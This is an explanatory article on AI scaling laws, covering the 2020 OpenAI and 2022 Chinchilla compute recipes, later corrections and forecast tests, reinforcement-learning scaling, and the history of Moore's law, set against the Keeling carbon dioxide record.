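# AI scaling laws as investment recipes that extend their own trend

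## What is a scaling law, and how does it differ from the carbon dioxide record?

In artificial intelligence (AI), a scaling law is a fitted equation that relates a model's error to its size and to the data and computing power used to train it. Researchers at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, published the best-known scaling laws for language models in January 2020. Developers use these laws to plan what to build, because they can estimate a model's error before they pay for it. A developer who trusts the estimate and pays for the model then adds the next point to the curve.

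AI scaling curves can be compared with two older curves. One is the record of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere, the jagged rising line that became the symbol of global warming. The other is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Chip makers came to use Moore's law as a planning target, but nobody who burns coal or oil uses the carbon dioxide record that way. This difference affects what the AI curves can be used to prove.

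### Compute, loss and the power law

A language model is a program that predicts text using a large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. In training, the program works through text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), predicts each next token, and adjusts its parameters slightly to reduce the error. Compute is the amount of calculation this takes, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. OpenAI's *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) puts the total at roughly six operations per parameter per token. A model with one billion parameters trained on twenty billion tokens therefore needs about 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

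Loss measures a model's error in predicting text. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Researchers take the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next token, then average over many positions. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of 0.5 would have a loss of 0.69. With a probability of 0.01 the loss would be 4.6, and with a probability of 1 it would be zero. Researchers measure loss on text the model did not see in training, so memorising the training text does not help.

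A power law holds between two quantities when one varies as a fixed power of the other. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024), in *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, give the area of a square as the simplest case: it varies as the second power of the side, so doubling the side always quadruples the area, however big the square was to begin with. The relation between compute and loss has the same form, except that the power is small and negative. Kaplan and colleagues fitted

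$$L = \left(\frac{C_c}{C}\right)^{0.05}$$

where *L* is the loss, *C* the compute (spent on a model of the best size for that budget, with enough data) and *C_c* a constant. The constant depends on incidental matters such as how the text is cut into tokens. The exponent, 0.05, governs how fast the error falls. Suppose a small model has a loss of 6:

| Compute, as a multiple of the start | Loss |
|---|---|
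| 1 | 6.0 |
| 10 | 5.3 |
| 1,000 | 4.2 |
| 100,000 | 3.4 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.0 |

Every tenfold increase in compute multiplies the loss by 0.89. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025) uses OpenAI's own graph to show that halving the loss takes about twenty doublings of compute, or a factor of a million. The returns diminish steeply, since the last step in the table takes 900,000 times the original compute budget and lowers the loss by less than 0.4. Researchers normally plot this relationship on logarithmic axes, where it appears as a straight line, so a quick glance doesn't show how much compute each improvement takes.

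Kaplan and colleagues tested the fit over a range that was broad for its time, training models with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters on 22 million to 23 billion tokens. Loss followed a power law in each of parameters, data and compute, as long as the other inputs were not the bottleneck. Doubling the parameters alone multiplied the loss by 0.95. They saw no bend at the upper end, though they noted that the line must flatten before the loss reaches zero.

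A scaling law is a line fitted to data. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie, writing in the London Review of Books in 2026, calls scaling laws "empirical generalisations, not laws of physics", and adds that they may break down. The formula relates compute to error and doesn't include the date, so the predicted error for a given amount of compute is the same whether the next large training run takes place next month or in 2060.

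### The carbon dioxide record

Charles David Keeling, a geochemist at the Scripps Institution of Oceanography, began measuring atmospheric carbon dioxide continuously in March 1958. He worked with an infrared gas analyser at an observatory high on the volcano Mauna Loa in Hawaii. The instrument measures the concentration of the gas by how much infrared light it absorbs. The first reading, on 29 March, was 313 parts per million. In May 2026 the monthly average there was 432.0, according to UC San Diego's *Annual Carbon Dioxide Peak Reaches 432 Parts per Million* (2026). Before the Industrial Revolution the level was about 280.

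Scientists had suspected for decades that atmospheric carbon dioxide was rising but could not show it. The historian Spencer Weart, writing for the American Institute of Physics, describes a Scandinavian network of 15 stations whose readings differed by as much as a factor of two, largely because the methods of analysis were poor. Most researchers thought the fluctuations were unavoidable and high precision was a waste of money. Keeling thought he could track down the sources of the noise. Roger Revelle, the Scripps oceanographer who helped to hire him, wanted only a single set of measurements that somebody could repeat a couple of decades later. But by 1960, with two full years of data from a second station in Antarctica, Keeling could report that the baseline had already risen, at about the rate one would expect if the oceans were not absorbing most industrial emissions.

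The line kept rising, each year visibly above the last. It zigzags within each year because northern plants take up carbon dioxide as they grow in spring and summer and release it as they decay. Readers can follow the graph without knowing any climate theory, which may be part of why it became, in Weart's words, "the primary icon of the greenhouse effect". Mulvaney's article for the History Channel's website quotes Weart calling it the discovery of "the possibility of global warming". The graph did not by itself establish that the planet was warming.

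The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) provides a check on the Scripps numbers. It has run its own measurements at Mauna Loa since 1974, with separate instruments and sampling protocols (Rock-Torcivia, 2026, *Atmospheric carbon dioxide hits record 431 ppm*). NOAA's figure for May 2026 was 432.3 parts per million, within a third of a part per million of the Scripps value.

People cause the rise in carbon dioxide, just as they cause the AI trends, but they use the two records differently. An electricity company decides how much coal to burn from the demand for power and the price of fuel, not from readings at Mauna Loa. Nor can any company tell from the graph whether burning another million tonnes would be profitable. Where the carbon dioxide record has changed behaviour, it has encouraged efforts to understand or limit the rise. By the early 1970s it was helping to launch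 a research programme on the effects of rising carbon dioxide, according to Monroe in *The History of the Keeling Curve*, and policymakers who want to limit climate change now use it as a benchmark. Ralph Keeling, who took over his father's programme, said he would like to see the curve "plateauing and even falling" (Meteorological Technology International, 2023).

Measuring carbon dioxide did depend on people believing the work was worthwhile. Budget cuts stopped the Scripps programme for a time in 1964, and it survived because Keeling fought for it. Losing the programme would have left a gap in the graph without changing the amount of carbon dioxide in the air.

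### Scaling law, compute trend, capability trend

People discussing "scaling" in AI tend to conflate the scaling law with two other things that, unlike the law, are plotted against time.

The compute trend is the yearly growth in the compute that developers use to train their largest models. *Trends in AI*, a set of running estimates from the research institute Epoch AI, puts this growth at five times a year for frontier language models since 2020, with a 90% interval of four to six times (as of November 2026). At five times a year, compute doubles every 5.2 months. Among the top five models, it has grown by a factor of about 10,000 over the whole period.

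Developers increased training compute by running more chips side by side, training for longer and buying better chips. Better chips account for the smaller share of the growth. Computing performance per dollar has grown by 49% a year since 2023, while the cost of training has risen 3.5-fold a year. Compute has grown 4.4-fold a year since 2010, and Epoch AI attributes most of that growth to increased spending.

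A scaling law can be used to forecast dates only when it is combined with this trend. If compute grows fivefold each year, the millionfold increase in the table above would take between eight and nine years. If compute only doubled each year, it would take twenty, even though the scaling law is the same. *The Race to Efficiency* (Lu, 2025) calls the classical laws "inherently static" for this reason and adds an assumed rate of improvement. In its model, the power supply stays constant and only efficiency improves. Cutting the loss by about a third then takes about twenty years if efficiency doubles every two years, the pace of Moore's law, and well under a decade if it doubles every six months.

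The capability trend is the rise over time in what models can do, as measured by tests. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number, has risen at the frontier by 14 points a year since September 2024. OpenAI introduced the first "reasoning" models that month, which work through a problem at length before answering. Models without this feature have improved by 6 points a year. The gap suggests that both new methods and larger training runs drive the capability trend, so it should not be treated as the scaling law plotted over time. Forethought also cites an estimate that algorithmic improvements cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of about three each year, and notes that they lower the constant in the scaling law without changing the exponent.

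There is also a theoretical gap between loss and capability. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin distinguish a weak scaling hypothesis, that loss falls as a power law of compute, from a strong one, that new abilities appear as loss falls. They argue that an experiment could refute the weak version but not the strong one, because the strong one makes no exact prediction about which abilities will appear or when. Enthusiasts have noticed the same problem. *The Scaling Hypothesis*, a 2020 essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, treated OpenAI's GPT-3 model as proof that scale works. Gwern asked there what would emerge if the loss halved again, but had no method for answering. A developer can therefore predict the next model's loss fairly well and still not know whether the model will be able to do a given job.

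Of the three, the capability trend looks most like the carbon dioxide record. Both are repeated measurements of an outcome over the years, and both go up. But AI developers aim at good test scores and advertise them, while emitters don't aim to raise the carbon dioxide reading. The compute trend looks like Moore's law, because both are regular doublings over calendar time of something an industry builds and pays for.

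A scaling law relates an input to an outcome and has no date in it, so it differs from both curves. Its closest relative in climate science is the share of fossil-fuel emissions that stays in the air. Monroe notes that assuming a share of 57 percent accounts well for the carbon dioxide record. This relation has no date in it either, and it yields a forecast only once somebody supplies the emissions. In late 2024, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, compared scaling laws with Moore's law because both are empirical observations and not physical laws (Fortune, 2025). He was right about that, but Moore's law, unlike a scaling law, is a rate per year.

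### Two readings of the feedback

People use the 57 percent figure and the exponent of 0.05 differently. An oil company gains nothing by knowing what share of its emissions stays in the air, but an AI developer who knows the exponent can work out what a larger training run should achieve and may decide on that basis to pay for it. The law then serves as a recipe, and the resulting spending extends the compute trend. People have drawn two conclusions from this loop that are in tension with each other.

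On one reading, the loop makes the curves unreliable as evidence of risk. Someone who cites their steady climb as proof that dangerous AI is coming needs evidence that does not depend on that belief or on the interests of those who hold it. If companies spend because they expect the climb to continue, and the climb continues because they spend, then the curve partly reflects their expectation. The carbon dioxide record does not have this problem, because the gas accumulates whether or not anyone expects it to.

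The other reading treats the same loop as evidence of deliberate acceleration, meaning that companies are speeding up AI progress on purpose. A company that follows a recipe has a fair idea of what the next purchase will bring, and it could decline to buy. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, writes that "the pursuit of scale was a choice", although its complaint is that the choice left a handful of firms in control of the market.

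## How does a scaling law tell a developer what to build next?

A developer planning a large training run usually knows the compute budget in advance, because it depends on the number of chips and the weeks available. The run costs so much that the developer can normally do it only once. The developer still has to choose how many parameters the model should have and how many tokens of text to train it on. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so with a fixed budget, a larger model must be trained on less text. A scaling law lets the developer choose both numbers using much cheaper experiments, and it also provides a forecast of the loss to show funders.

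### The procedure

1. Train a series of small models of different sizes on different amounts of text, keeping the design and the kind of data the same.
2. Fit a curve to their final losses.
3. Extend the curve to the budget of the large run.
4. Pick the combination of parameters and tokens with the lowest predicted loss at that budget.
5. Train the large model and compare its loss with the forecast.

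*Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) gives the forecast in step 3 as

$$\hat{L}(C_f) = \hat{L}_\infty + \hat{A}\,C_f^{-\hat{\alpha}}$$

where *C_f* is the future budget and the hats mark values estimated from the small runs. The first term is a floor. Nobody can predict natural text perfectly, so some loss remains however much compute the developer spends. The second term is the part that more compute can remove. Before committing the money, a developer can leave the largest of the small runs out of the fit and see whether the curve predicts them.

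Small errors in the exponent matter more the further ahead the forecast reaches. If the estimate of *α* is off by 0.01, the forecast of the removable part of the loss is off by about 2 percent at ten times the compute of the small runs, and by 7 percent at a thousand times. A close fit to the small runs therefore doesn't guarantee an accurate forecast. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) makes this point about much of the literature, which reports how well a formula fits existing runs even though its practical use is to extrapolate beyond them.

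### The 2020 recipe: mostly a larger model

Under Kaplan and colleagues' law, ten times the compute cuts the loss by 11 percent only if the developer splits the compute well between model size and training text. In their best split, parameters grow as compute to the power 0.73 and tokens as compute to the power 0.27. A developer with ten times the compute should therefore train a model 5.4 times larger on 1.9 times as much text.

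This seems to conflict with their separate fits, in which the loss falls faster with data (an exponent of 0.095) than with parameters (0.076). *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the two results are compatible because a larger model needs fewer tokens and fewer training steps to reach a given loss. Kaplan and colleagues therefore advised developers to train large models and stop early, when the loss is about 10 percent above the value it would eventually reach. Their method uses 2.7 times as many parameters but 65 percent less compute than training a model to within 2 percent of its final loss, and it reaches the same loss.

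They also calculated that their own recipe must fail at some point. It adds data so slowly as compute grows that the loss forecast from compute eventually falls below the lowest loss that much data allows. They estimated this would happen at roughly 9 × 10²³ FLOP, with a trillion parameters and a trillion tokens, but warned that these figures could be off by a factor of ten either way.

The law influenced the size of GPT-3 and several later models, according to *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (Porian, Wortsman and colleagues, 2024). OpenAI trained GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens. Other developers then built models up to three times as large and trained them on about the same amount of text.

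### The 2022 recipe: model and data in step

A team at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, arrived at a different split in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022). They trained over 400 models, from 70 million to 16 billion parameters, and estimated the best split in three ways.

- They followed the loss of each model through training and noted which model had the lowest loss at each level of compute.
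- They fixed nine budgets, from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, and trained models of many sizes at each. Plotted against model size, the losses at one budget form a valley, since a very small model lacks capacity and a very large one gets too little text. The bottom of the valley marks the best size for that budget.
- They fitted a single formula for the loss to all the runs.

The exponents for parameters came out at 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46, against 0.73 in the earlier work. Parameters and tokens should thus grow at about the same rate. The gap between the two recipes widens as budgets rise:

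| Increase in compute | OpenAI 2020: parameters | OpenAI 2020: tokens | DeepMind 2022: parameters | DeepMind 2022: tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10× | 5.4× | 1.9× | 3.2× | 3.2× |
| 100× | 29× | 3.5× | 10× | 10× |
| 1,000× | 155× | 6.5× | 32× | 32× |

DeepMind tested the new estimates against Gopher, its existing 280-billion-parameter model. The estimates put the best size for Gopher's compute budget at between 40 and 70 billion parameters. With about the same compute, the team trained Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, on 1.4 trillion tokens. That budget was some 190 times the largest of the nine fixed budgets, so the choice of size relied on extrapolating far beyond them.

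| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | 530 billion | 270 billion | 0.5 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 |

Chinchilla beat Gopher on nearly every task tested. On MMLU, a benchmark of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, it scored 67.6 percent to Gopher's 60.0 and did better in 51 subjects. On 62 varied tasks from the BIG-bench collection, it averaged 65.1 percent to Gopher's 54.4. It also costs far less to run because it is a quarter of the size.

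A comparison of two models is weak evidence for a law, as Hoffmann and colleagues acknowledged. They had also changed the optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the parameters) and the mix of data. Their smaller experiment better isolates the effect of how compute is split between parameters and data. They trained two models with 10²¹ FLOP each, one with the 4.7 billion parameters given by the 2020 recipe and one with the 2.8 billion given by their own. The smaller model ended with the lower loss.

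### Why the recipes disagreed

Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the learning rate, which sets how far the parameters move at each step. Developers normally lower it towards the end of a run, which improves the final loss. The OpenAI team had used the same long schedule for every model. When they evaluated a model early, its learning rate was therefore still high, and its loss was worse than it would have been in a run planned to end there.

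Porian and colleagues tested this explanation and rejected it. They reproduced the 2020 result, then changed one thing at a time across more than 900 training runs. These are the exponents for parameters on one of their two datasets:

| Set-up | Exponent |
|---|---|
| Close copy of the 2020 set-up | 0.86 |
| Count the compute used by the model's final layer | 0.70 |
| Shorten the warm-up for small models | 0.60 |
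| Fit the decay of the learning rate to each run | 0.57 |
| Tune the optimiser for each model size, without any decay | 0.52 |

On the other dataset, the last exponent was 0.50. Runs without any decay agreed with Chinchilla, so the 2022 result cannot depend on decay.

The larger corrections concern very small models. The final layer turns the model's internal numbers into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. It uses a modest share of a large model's compute but most of a tiny model's, so leaving it out of the compute count distorts the small-model end of the curve. The warm-up, when the learning rate rises at the start of training, lasted about 1.6 billion tokens for every model size, so small models had to train on more text than they needed just to complete it. Both errors made small models seem to need relatively more data, so the best model size appeared to grow too steeply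 with compute.

Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, reached a similar conclusion by a different method. The OpenAI team had left embedding parameters, which hold the model's numerical representation of each token, out of its parameter counts. When Pearce and Song used the Chinchilla formula to simulate models of the sizes used in 2020 and also left out the embeddings, the exponent rose to between 0.74 and 0.78. They then trained five tiny models and got an exponent of 0.49 counting all the parameters and 0.74 without the embeddings.

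So for about two years, developers spent very large budgets following a wrong recipe, whose slope came partly from how researchers had counted. The mistake affected the shape of the models more than the case for using more compute, because both recipes predicted a lower loss for a larger budget.

### The three-term formula and its correction

The formula Hoffmann and colleagues fitted to their runs is

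$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of tokens. *E* is the floor, the unpredictability of text itself. The second term is the loss due to the model's limited size, and the third is the loss due to its limited training.

The constants they published do not fit their own data well. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) found this in *Chinchilla Scaling* without access to the original data. They read each model's size and compute from the position of its dot on a graph in the original paper, and its loss from the dot's colour, which gave them 240 usable runs to refit.

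| | *E* | *A* | *α* | *B* | *β* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original fit, 2022 | 1.6934 | 406.4 | 0.3392 | 410.7 | 0.2849 |
| Replication, 2024 | 1.8172 | 482.0 | 0.3478 | 2085.4 | 0.3658 |

Besiroglu and colleagues found two causes. The paper rounded *β* to 0.28, which inflates the data term by about 13 percent at 100 billion tokens. The fitting program also stopped too early because the original team averaged the errors over the runs instead of summing them, as one of the lead authors later confirmed. The early stop also explains some implausibly precise results, such as the range of 0.454 to 0.455 for the parameter exponent, which would have taken around 600,000 training runs to establish.

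Because of the error, the published constants imply about 70 tokens per parameter at Chinchilla's budget, although the team had used 20. The corrected constants imply about 20, in line with the two other methods. The advice was therefore sound, even though the formula that seemed to summarise it was inaccurate. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) re-examined the work and also found the advice robust.

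The floor also changes what a developer can expect more compute to achieve. The simplest 2020 fit has an exponent of 0.057 for loss against compute, while the Chinchilla formula has 0.178, which applies only to the loss above the floor. Pearce and Song attribute this difference partly to the 2020 law's lack of a floor. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) warns that omitting the floor can make an exponent look less than half its true size.

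With the corrected constants, using ten times as much compute removes about a third of the loss above the floor. Going from 10²⁰ to 10²¹ FLOP lowers the total loss by about 10 percent, close to the 11 percent predicted by the 2020 exponent. Going from 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ FLOP lowers it by only 2.4 percent, because most of the remaining loss is the floor. A developer who applied the 2020 exponent at that scale would expect more than four times that improvement. Small reductions can still matter. The same constants put Gopher's loss at 2.00 and Chinchilla's at 1.97, and Chinchilla scored 7.6 points higher on MMLU.

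### Spending 10²⁴ FLOP

At the best split, making the model 1 percent larger and training it on 1 percent more text lower the loss by the same amount. If one of them helped more, the developer could gain by moving compute towards it. Near Chinchilla's scale this balance falls at about 20 tokens per parameter, which turns the recipe into simple arithmetic. Putting *D* = 20*N* into *C* = 6*ND* gives *C* = 120*N*², and so

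$$N = \sqrt{\frac{C}{120}}$$

For a budget of 10²⁴ FLOP, *N* is 91 billion parameters and *D* is 1.8 trillion tokens. The corrected formula shows what happens if the developer spends the same budget differently:

| Parameters | Tokens | Loss from limited size | Loss from limited data | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 billion | 5.6 trillion | 0.109 | 0.045 | 1.972 |
| 91 billion | 1.8 trillion | 0.074 | 0.068 | 1.960 |
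| 300 billion | 0.56 trillion | 0.049 | 0.105 | 1.972 |

For a given compute budget, loss changes little near the best model size. A model three times too large or too small misses the best loss by only 0.012. The difference is more significant in compute, since a model of the best size could reach the same loss, 1.972, on about 63 percent of the budget. Still, a developer with a good reason to choose a different size gives up fairly little by doing so.

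The usual reason is to save compute when the model is used. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token, so the 30-billion-parameter model needs a third of the compute of the 91-billion one. By the corrected formula, the smaller model must train on about 13 trillion tokens to match the larger one's loss, which takes 2.4 times the larger model's training compute. The savings from running the smaller model make up for the extra training compute once it has processed around 11 trillion tokens for users. This estimate is rough because it extrapolates the formula to about 440 tokens per parameter, but it shows why a widely used model should be smaller than the recipe based on training compute alone would make it.

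Pearce and Song credit Chinchilla with starting a trend towards smaller models and more data. Developers later trained well past 20 tokens per parameter on purpose, to get models that are cheap to use. The best ratio also depends on the quality of the training data. Bi and colleagues (2024), cited by Besiroglu and colleagues, confirmed that parameters and data should grow roughly in proportion, but found that better data call for fewer tokens per parameter. Twenty to one is thus a good starting point for a developer who cares only about training cost, but few commercial developers care only about that.

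### How well do the forecasts hold?

The best-known forecast is OpenAI's prediction of GPT-4's final loss. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes fitting a power law with a floor to models that used at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. Shortly after the large run began, and without looking at its partial results, OpenAI used this fit to predict the final loss on a body of its internal code. In the published graph, GPT-4's actual loss falls on the predicted curve. OpenAI said it did this work because tuning a model of that size by trial and error is impractical, so the settings have to carry over from small models.

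OpenAI also forecast GPT-4's coding ability. It predicted the model's success rate on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, from the results of models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute. It set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The forecasts were close for most groups, although GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest one. Forecasting failed on a different task, where earlier models had become worse as they grew but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

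This evidence is impressive, but OpenAI was reporting its own success and withheld the model's size, compute and data, so no outsider could repeat the fit. A developer also has little reason to publish a forecast that turned out to be wrong.

Open projects now provide a better check. The Delphi suite from the Marin Community consists of 88 training runs that share one design. *Meta Models* (2026) uses 81 runs of up to 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP to predict the seven larger ones, the largest of which used 333 times the compute of the largest run in the fit. The Delphi team's own earlier forecast missed by 0.018 on average, a plain Chinchilla formula by 0.149, and a machine-learning method that corrects the formula's errors by 0.009. The plain formula's error is several times the gap between Gopher and Chinchilla. A developer who relies on it could therefore get the broad trend right and still be unable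 to tell a good run from a mediocre one.

Other tests also show that forecasts can reach far and that the choice of formula matters. In *Predict before you train* (2026), physicists applied the same procedure to models of particle collisions and predicted the losses of five held-out runs, at up to 113 times the fitted compute, to within 1 percent. *Skaling* (2026) compares formulas on a large collection of language-model runs. When the formulas were fitted to only a sparse selection of these runs, the Chinchilla formula had about six times the error of the paper's own formula on the most distant runs. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) deals with the related problem that several sets of constants can fit the same small runs almost equally well.

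These scaling laws predict loss, and test scores are harder to forecast. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) traces part of the difficulty to multiple-choice tests. A model's answer depends on the probabilities it gives to the wrong options as well as the right one, and its skill at predicting the correct text doesn't determine the probabilities of the wrong options.

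### Recipes for reinforcement learning

Predicting text is now only the first stage of training. In a later stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts problems and the training program rewards successful attempts, which makes similar attempts more likely. Developers have used this method to build reasoning models and have quickly increased the compute they spend on it. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports a more than tenfold increase between OpenAI's o1 and o3 models.

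The team, mostly at Meta and US universities, wanted for this stage what developers already had for the first: a way to judge a large run from a small one. They measured the success rate on held-out mathematics problems, which cannot exceed 100 percent, so they replaced the power law with an S-shaped curve:

$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{mid}/C)^B}$$

*R₀* is the success rate at the start, *A* is the ceiling, and *C_mid* is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain. *B* sets how steep the curve is. When *B* is about 2, a typical value in the experiments, the model reaches 80 percent of its possible gain at twice *C_mid* and 94 percent at four times *C_mid*. So returns diminish much more abruptly than they do for loss in the first stage.

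Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of computing on one AI chip) to compare training methods. They combined the best choices into a method called ScaleRL and ran it for 100,000 GPU-hours on a model with 8 billion parameters. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours closely predicted the results of the rest of the run. For a larger model, a curve fitted to the first 16,000 GPU-hours predicted the results up to 45,000.

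The main lesson for a developer is that methods have different performance ceilings. Some methods looked better on a small budget but ended up worse on a large one, so a developer who chose by early results could spend a large budget approaching a low ceiling. In one comparison, doing the model's final calculation at higher numerical precision raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Based on three repeated runs, the error on a ceiling is about 0.02, so a developer can detect the 0.09 difference before paying for the full run.

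These forecasts extrapolate by only a factor of two or three, whereas those for loss extrapolated by a factor of 333 in the Delphi suite and, OpenAI claimed, ten thousand. The test problems also came from the same collection as the training problems. When the team used smaller batches, scores on those problems kept rising while scores on outside benchmarks stalled, and the fitted curve would not have shown the stall.

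*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares the S-shaped curve with a simpler law in which each doubling of compute adds a fixed amount to the score. Both fit the runs almost perfectly. Their forecasts for up to twice the compute used in the fit were highly reliable in mathematics and less steady in coding and planning. Only the S-shaped curve has a ceiling, and the plateau that would distinguish the two laws typically appears only at budgets most researchers cannot reach. A developer can use either law to plan the next doubling, but not to determine how many more doublings will be worth paying for.

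### Compute spent while answering

A developer can also spend compute after training, by letting the model reason for longer or try a problem many times. At two operations per parameter per token, a 32,000-token answer from the 91-billion-parameter model takes about 6 × 10¹⁵ FLOP. About 170 million such answers use as much compute as the training run.

If a model solves a problem with probability *p* on each independent attempt, the chance that *k* attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)^*k*. When *p* is 1 percent, a hundred attempts all fail 37 percent of the time, and five hundred all fail less than 1 percent of the time. The failure rate falls exponentially on a single problem but more slowly across a whole test, because the easy problems are soon solved and the hard ones remain. If enough problems have very small chances of success, the average failure rate follows a power law. *How Do Large Language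 Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) examines where such power laws come from.

The forecast then depends on how many problems the model can solve only very rarely, which is hard to measure. After a hundred failures, a developer cannot tell a one-in-ten-thousand chance of success from no chance. OpenAI faced the same difficulty with HumanEval and restricted its forecast to problems that every model could solve at least once, given enough attempts. More attempts also help only if a person or program can identify the correct answer among them, as programs can for many mathematics and coding problems.

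When Khatri and colleagues raised the limit on reasoning length during reinforcement learning from 14,000 to 32,000 tokens, the model improved more slowly at first but reached a higher performance ceiling. Curves fitted to the first half of the run predicted the later advantage. Longer answers require more compute both in training and each time the model is used.

The 2022 recipe divided one budget between parameters and text, but developers now have to divide theirs among the first stage of training, reinforcement learning and running the trained model. Khatri and colleagues leave to future work a law that covers both the first stage and reinforcement learning. Until developers have such a law, they can forecast the results of each stage to some extent but must divide the budget largely by judgement.

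## How did Moore's law come to steer the industry it described?

Chip makers planned around a fitted curve for decades before AI developers did. That curve, Moore's law, began as a short extrapolation in a trade magazine, and hardly anyone planned by it for the first ten years. It gained influence later, when falling behind its pace put firms at a competitive disadvantage and the industry's own committees turned that pace into a schedule.

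### The forecasts of 1965 and 1975

Gordon Moore, director of research and development at the Californian chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor, wrote about the cost of chips in the April 1965 issue of *Electronics*. He argued that adding components to a simple chip lowered the cost of each one, because the chip cost about the same to make however many it carried. But a more complex chip was also more likely to contain a defect, and one defect could ruin the whole chip. The cost per component therefore fell at first and then rose as chips became more complex.

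A simplified model shows where the lowest cost lies. Suppose a chip costs *K* to make and each of its *n* components has a small chance *q* of being faulty. A fraction of about *e*^(−*qn*) of the chips will work, so each working component costs

$$c(n) = \frac{K}{n\,e^{-qn}}$$

This cost is lowest when *n* = 1/*q*. The cheapest design has about ten components if one in ten is faulty, and about fifty if engineers cut the fault rate to one in fifty. Moore estimated the cheapest size at about 10 components in 1962 and 50 in 1965, according to *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law* (Tuomi, 2002).

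Moore then plotted five real chips, treating each as the cheapest of its year. They ranged from a single transistor from 1959 to a chip that Fairchild had not yet released. The number of components had doubled roughly every year, and he saw no reason for this to stop within ten years. He forecast about 65,000 components in 1975, which is sixteen doublings from one component in 1959. He thought reaching that number would take engineering effort but no new science.

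DeepMind's researchers later connected the low points of their loss curves, much as Moore had connected his. Moore's low points were for successive years, whereas DeepMind's were for successive compute budgets, so only Moore's line has dates on it.

Others in the industry had noticed the same growth. In *Moore's Law at Forty*, Moore (2006) recalled that he was "not alone in making projections" and mentioned a 1964 panel of executives from several leading semiconductor companies.

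In 1975 Moore, who had by then co-founded Intel, returned to his forecast at an engineering conference. He split the 64,000-fold growth in components per chip since 1959 into three factors. The most complex chips were about 20 times larger, and finer lines let engineers pack components about 32 times more densely. He credited the remaining factor of 100 to clever design that wasted less of the chip's surface. He thought designers had nearly exhausted these savings, because a new kind of memory, the charge-coupled device, would leave little space to save. He therefore predicted that the number of components would double only about every two years by the end of the decade.

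The new memory failed commercially because natural background radiation disturbed it. The slowdown then came almost immediately, so chips carried fewer components than Moore had predicted, though he was about right on the new rate of growth.

Tuomi objects that the 1965 forecast never came true. The 1975 chip that Moore offered as confirmation stored 16,384 bits. His graph shows it at roughly 32,000 components, but his calculation used 64,000. The objection is fair, but after sixteen predicted doublings, a factor of two is an error of one year. A more serious objection is that the original forecast was about the chip that was cheapest per component, and this one, which Intel withdrew within months, probably wasn't.

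Moore's graph also had no points between 1965 and 1968. He wanted to show the limit of what manufacturers could achieve, and he explained in 1979 that few products of those years had come near it. Robert Noyce, who co-founded Intel with Moore, reprinted the graph in *Science* in 1977 with a caption that made it look like a record of chips in general, and published a similar article in *Scientific American* that year. Many other writers copied Noyce's graphs, which gave readers the impression of nearly twenty years of unbroken regularity. Noyce also popularized the phrase "Moore's law", which Moore credited to Carver Mead, an engineer at the California Institute of Technology.

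Moore later said he doubted anyone in 1975 was planning a business around his forecast. If he was right, belief in the law cannot explain the first fifteen or so years of the curve.

### One name for several trends

As the law became famous, people changed what it measured. The table follows Tuomi's history and shows the growth each version implies over a decade.

| Period | What doubles | Doubling time | Growth in ten years |
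|---|---|---|---|
| 1965 | Components on the chip with the lowest cost per component | 1 year | 1,024× |
| 1975 | Components on the most complex chips | 2 years | 32× |
| 1980s | Transistors on a chip | 18 months | about 100× |
| Early 1990s | Processing power of a microprocessor | 18 months | about 100× |
| Later 1990s | Computing power at a fixed price | 18 months | about 100× |

Moore denied coming up with the most popular doubling time, 18 months: "I never said 18 months. I said one year, and then two years." He traced the figure to an Intel colleague who had combined the two-year doubling of components with rising chip speeds. As late as 2002, Intel's website still attributed the 18-month version to Moore's 1965 article.

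The versions of Moore's law differ, and some are false. If the price of computing halved every 18 months, it would fall by 37 percent a year. Studies available in the early 1990s estimated the actual fall, adjusted for quality, at 20 to 30 percent a year.

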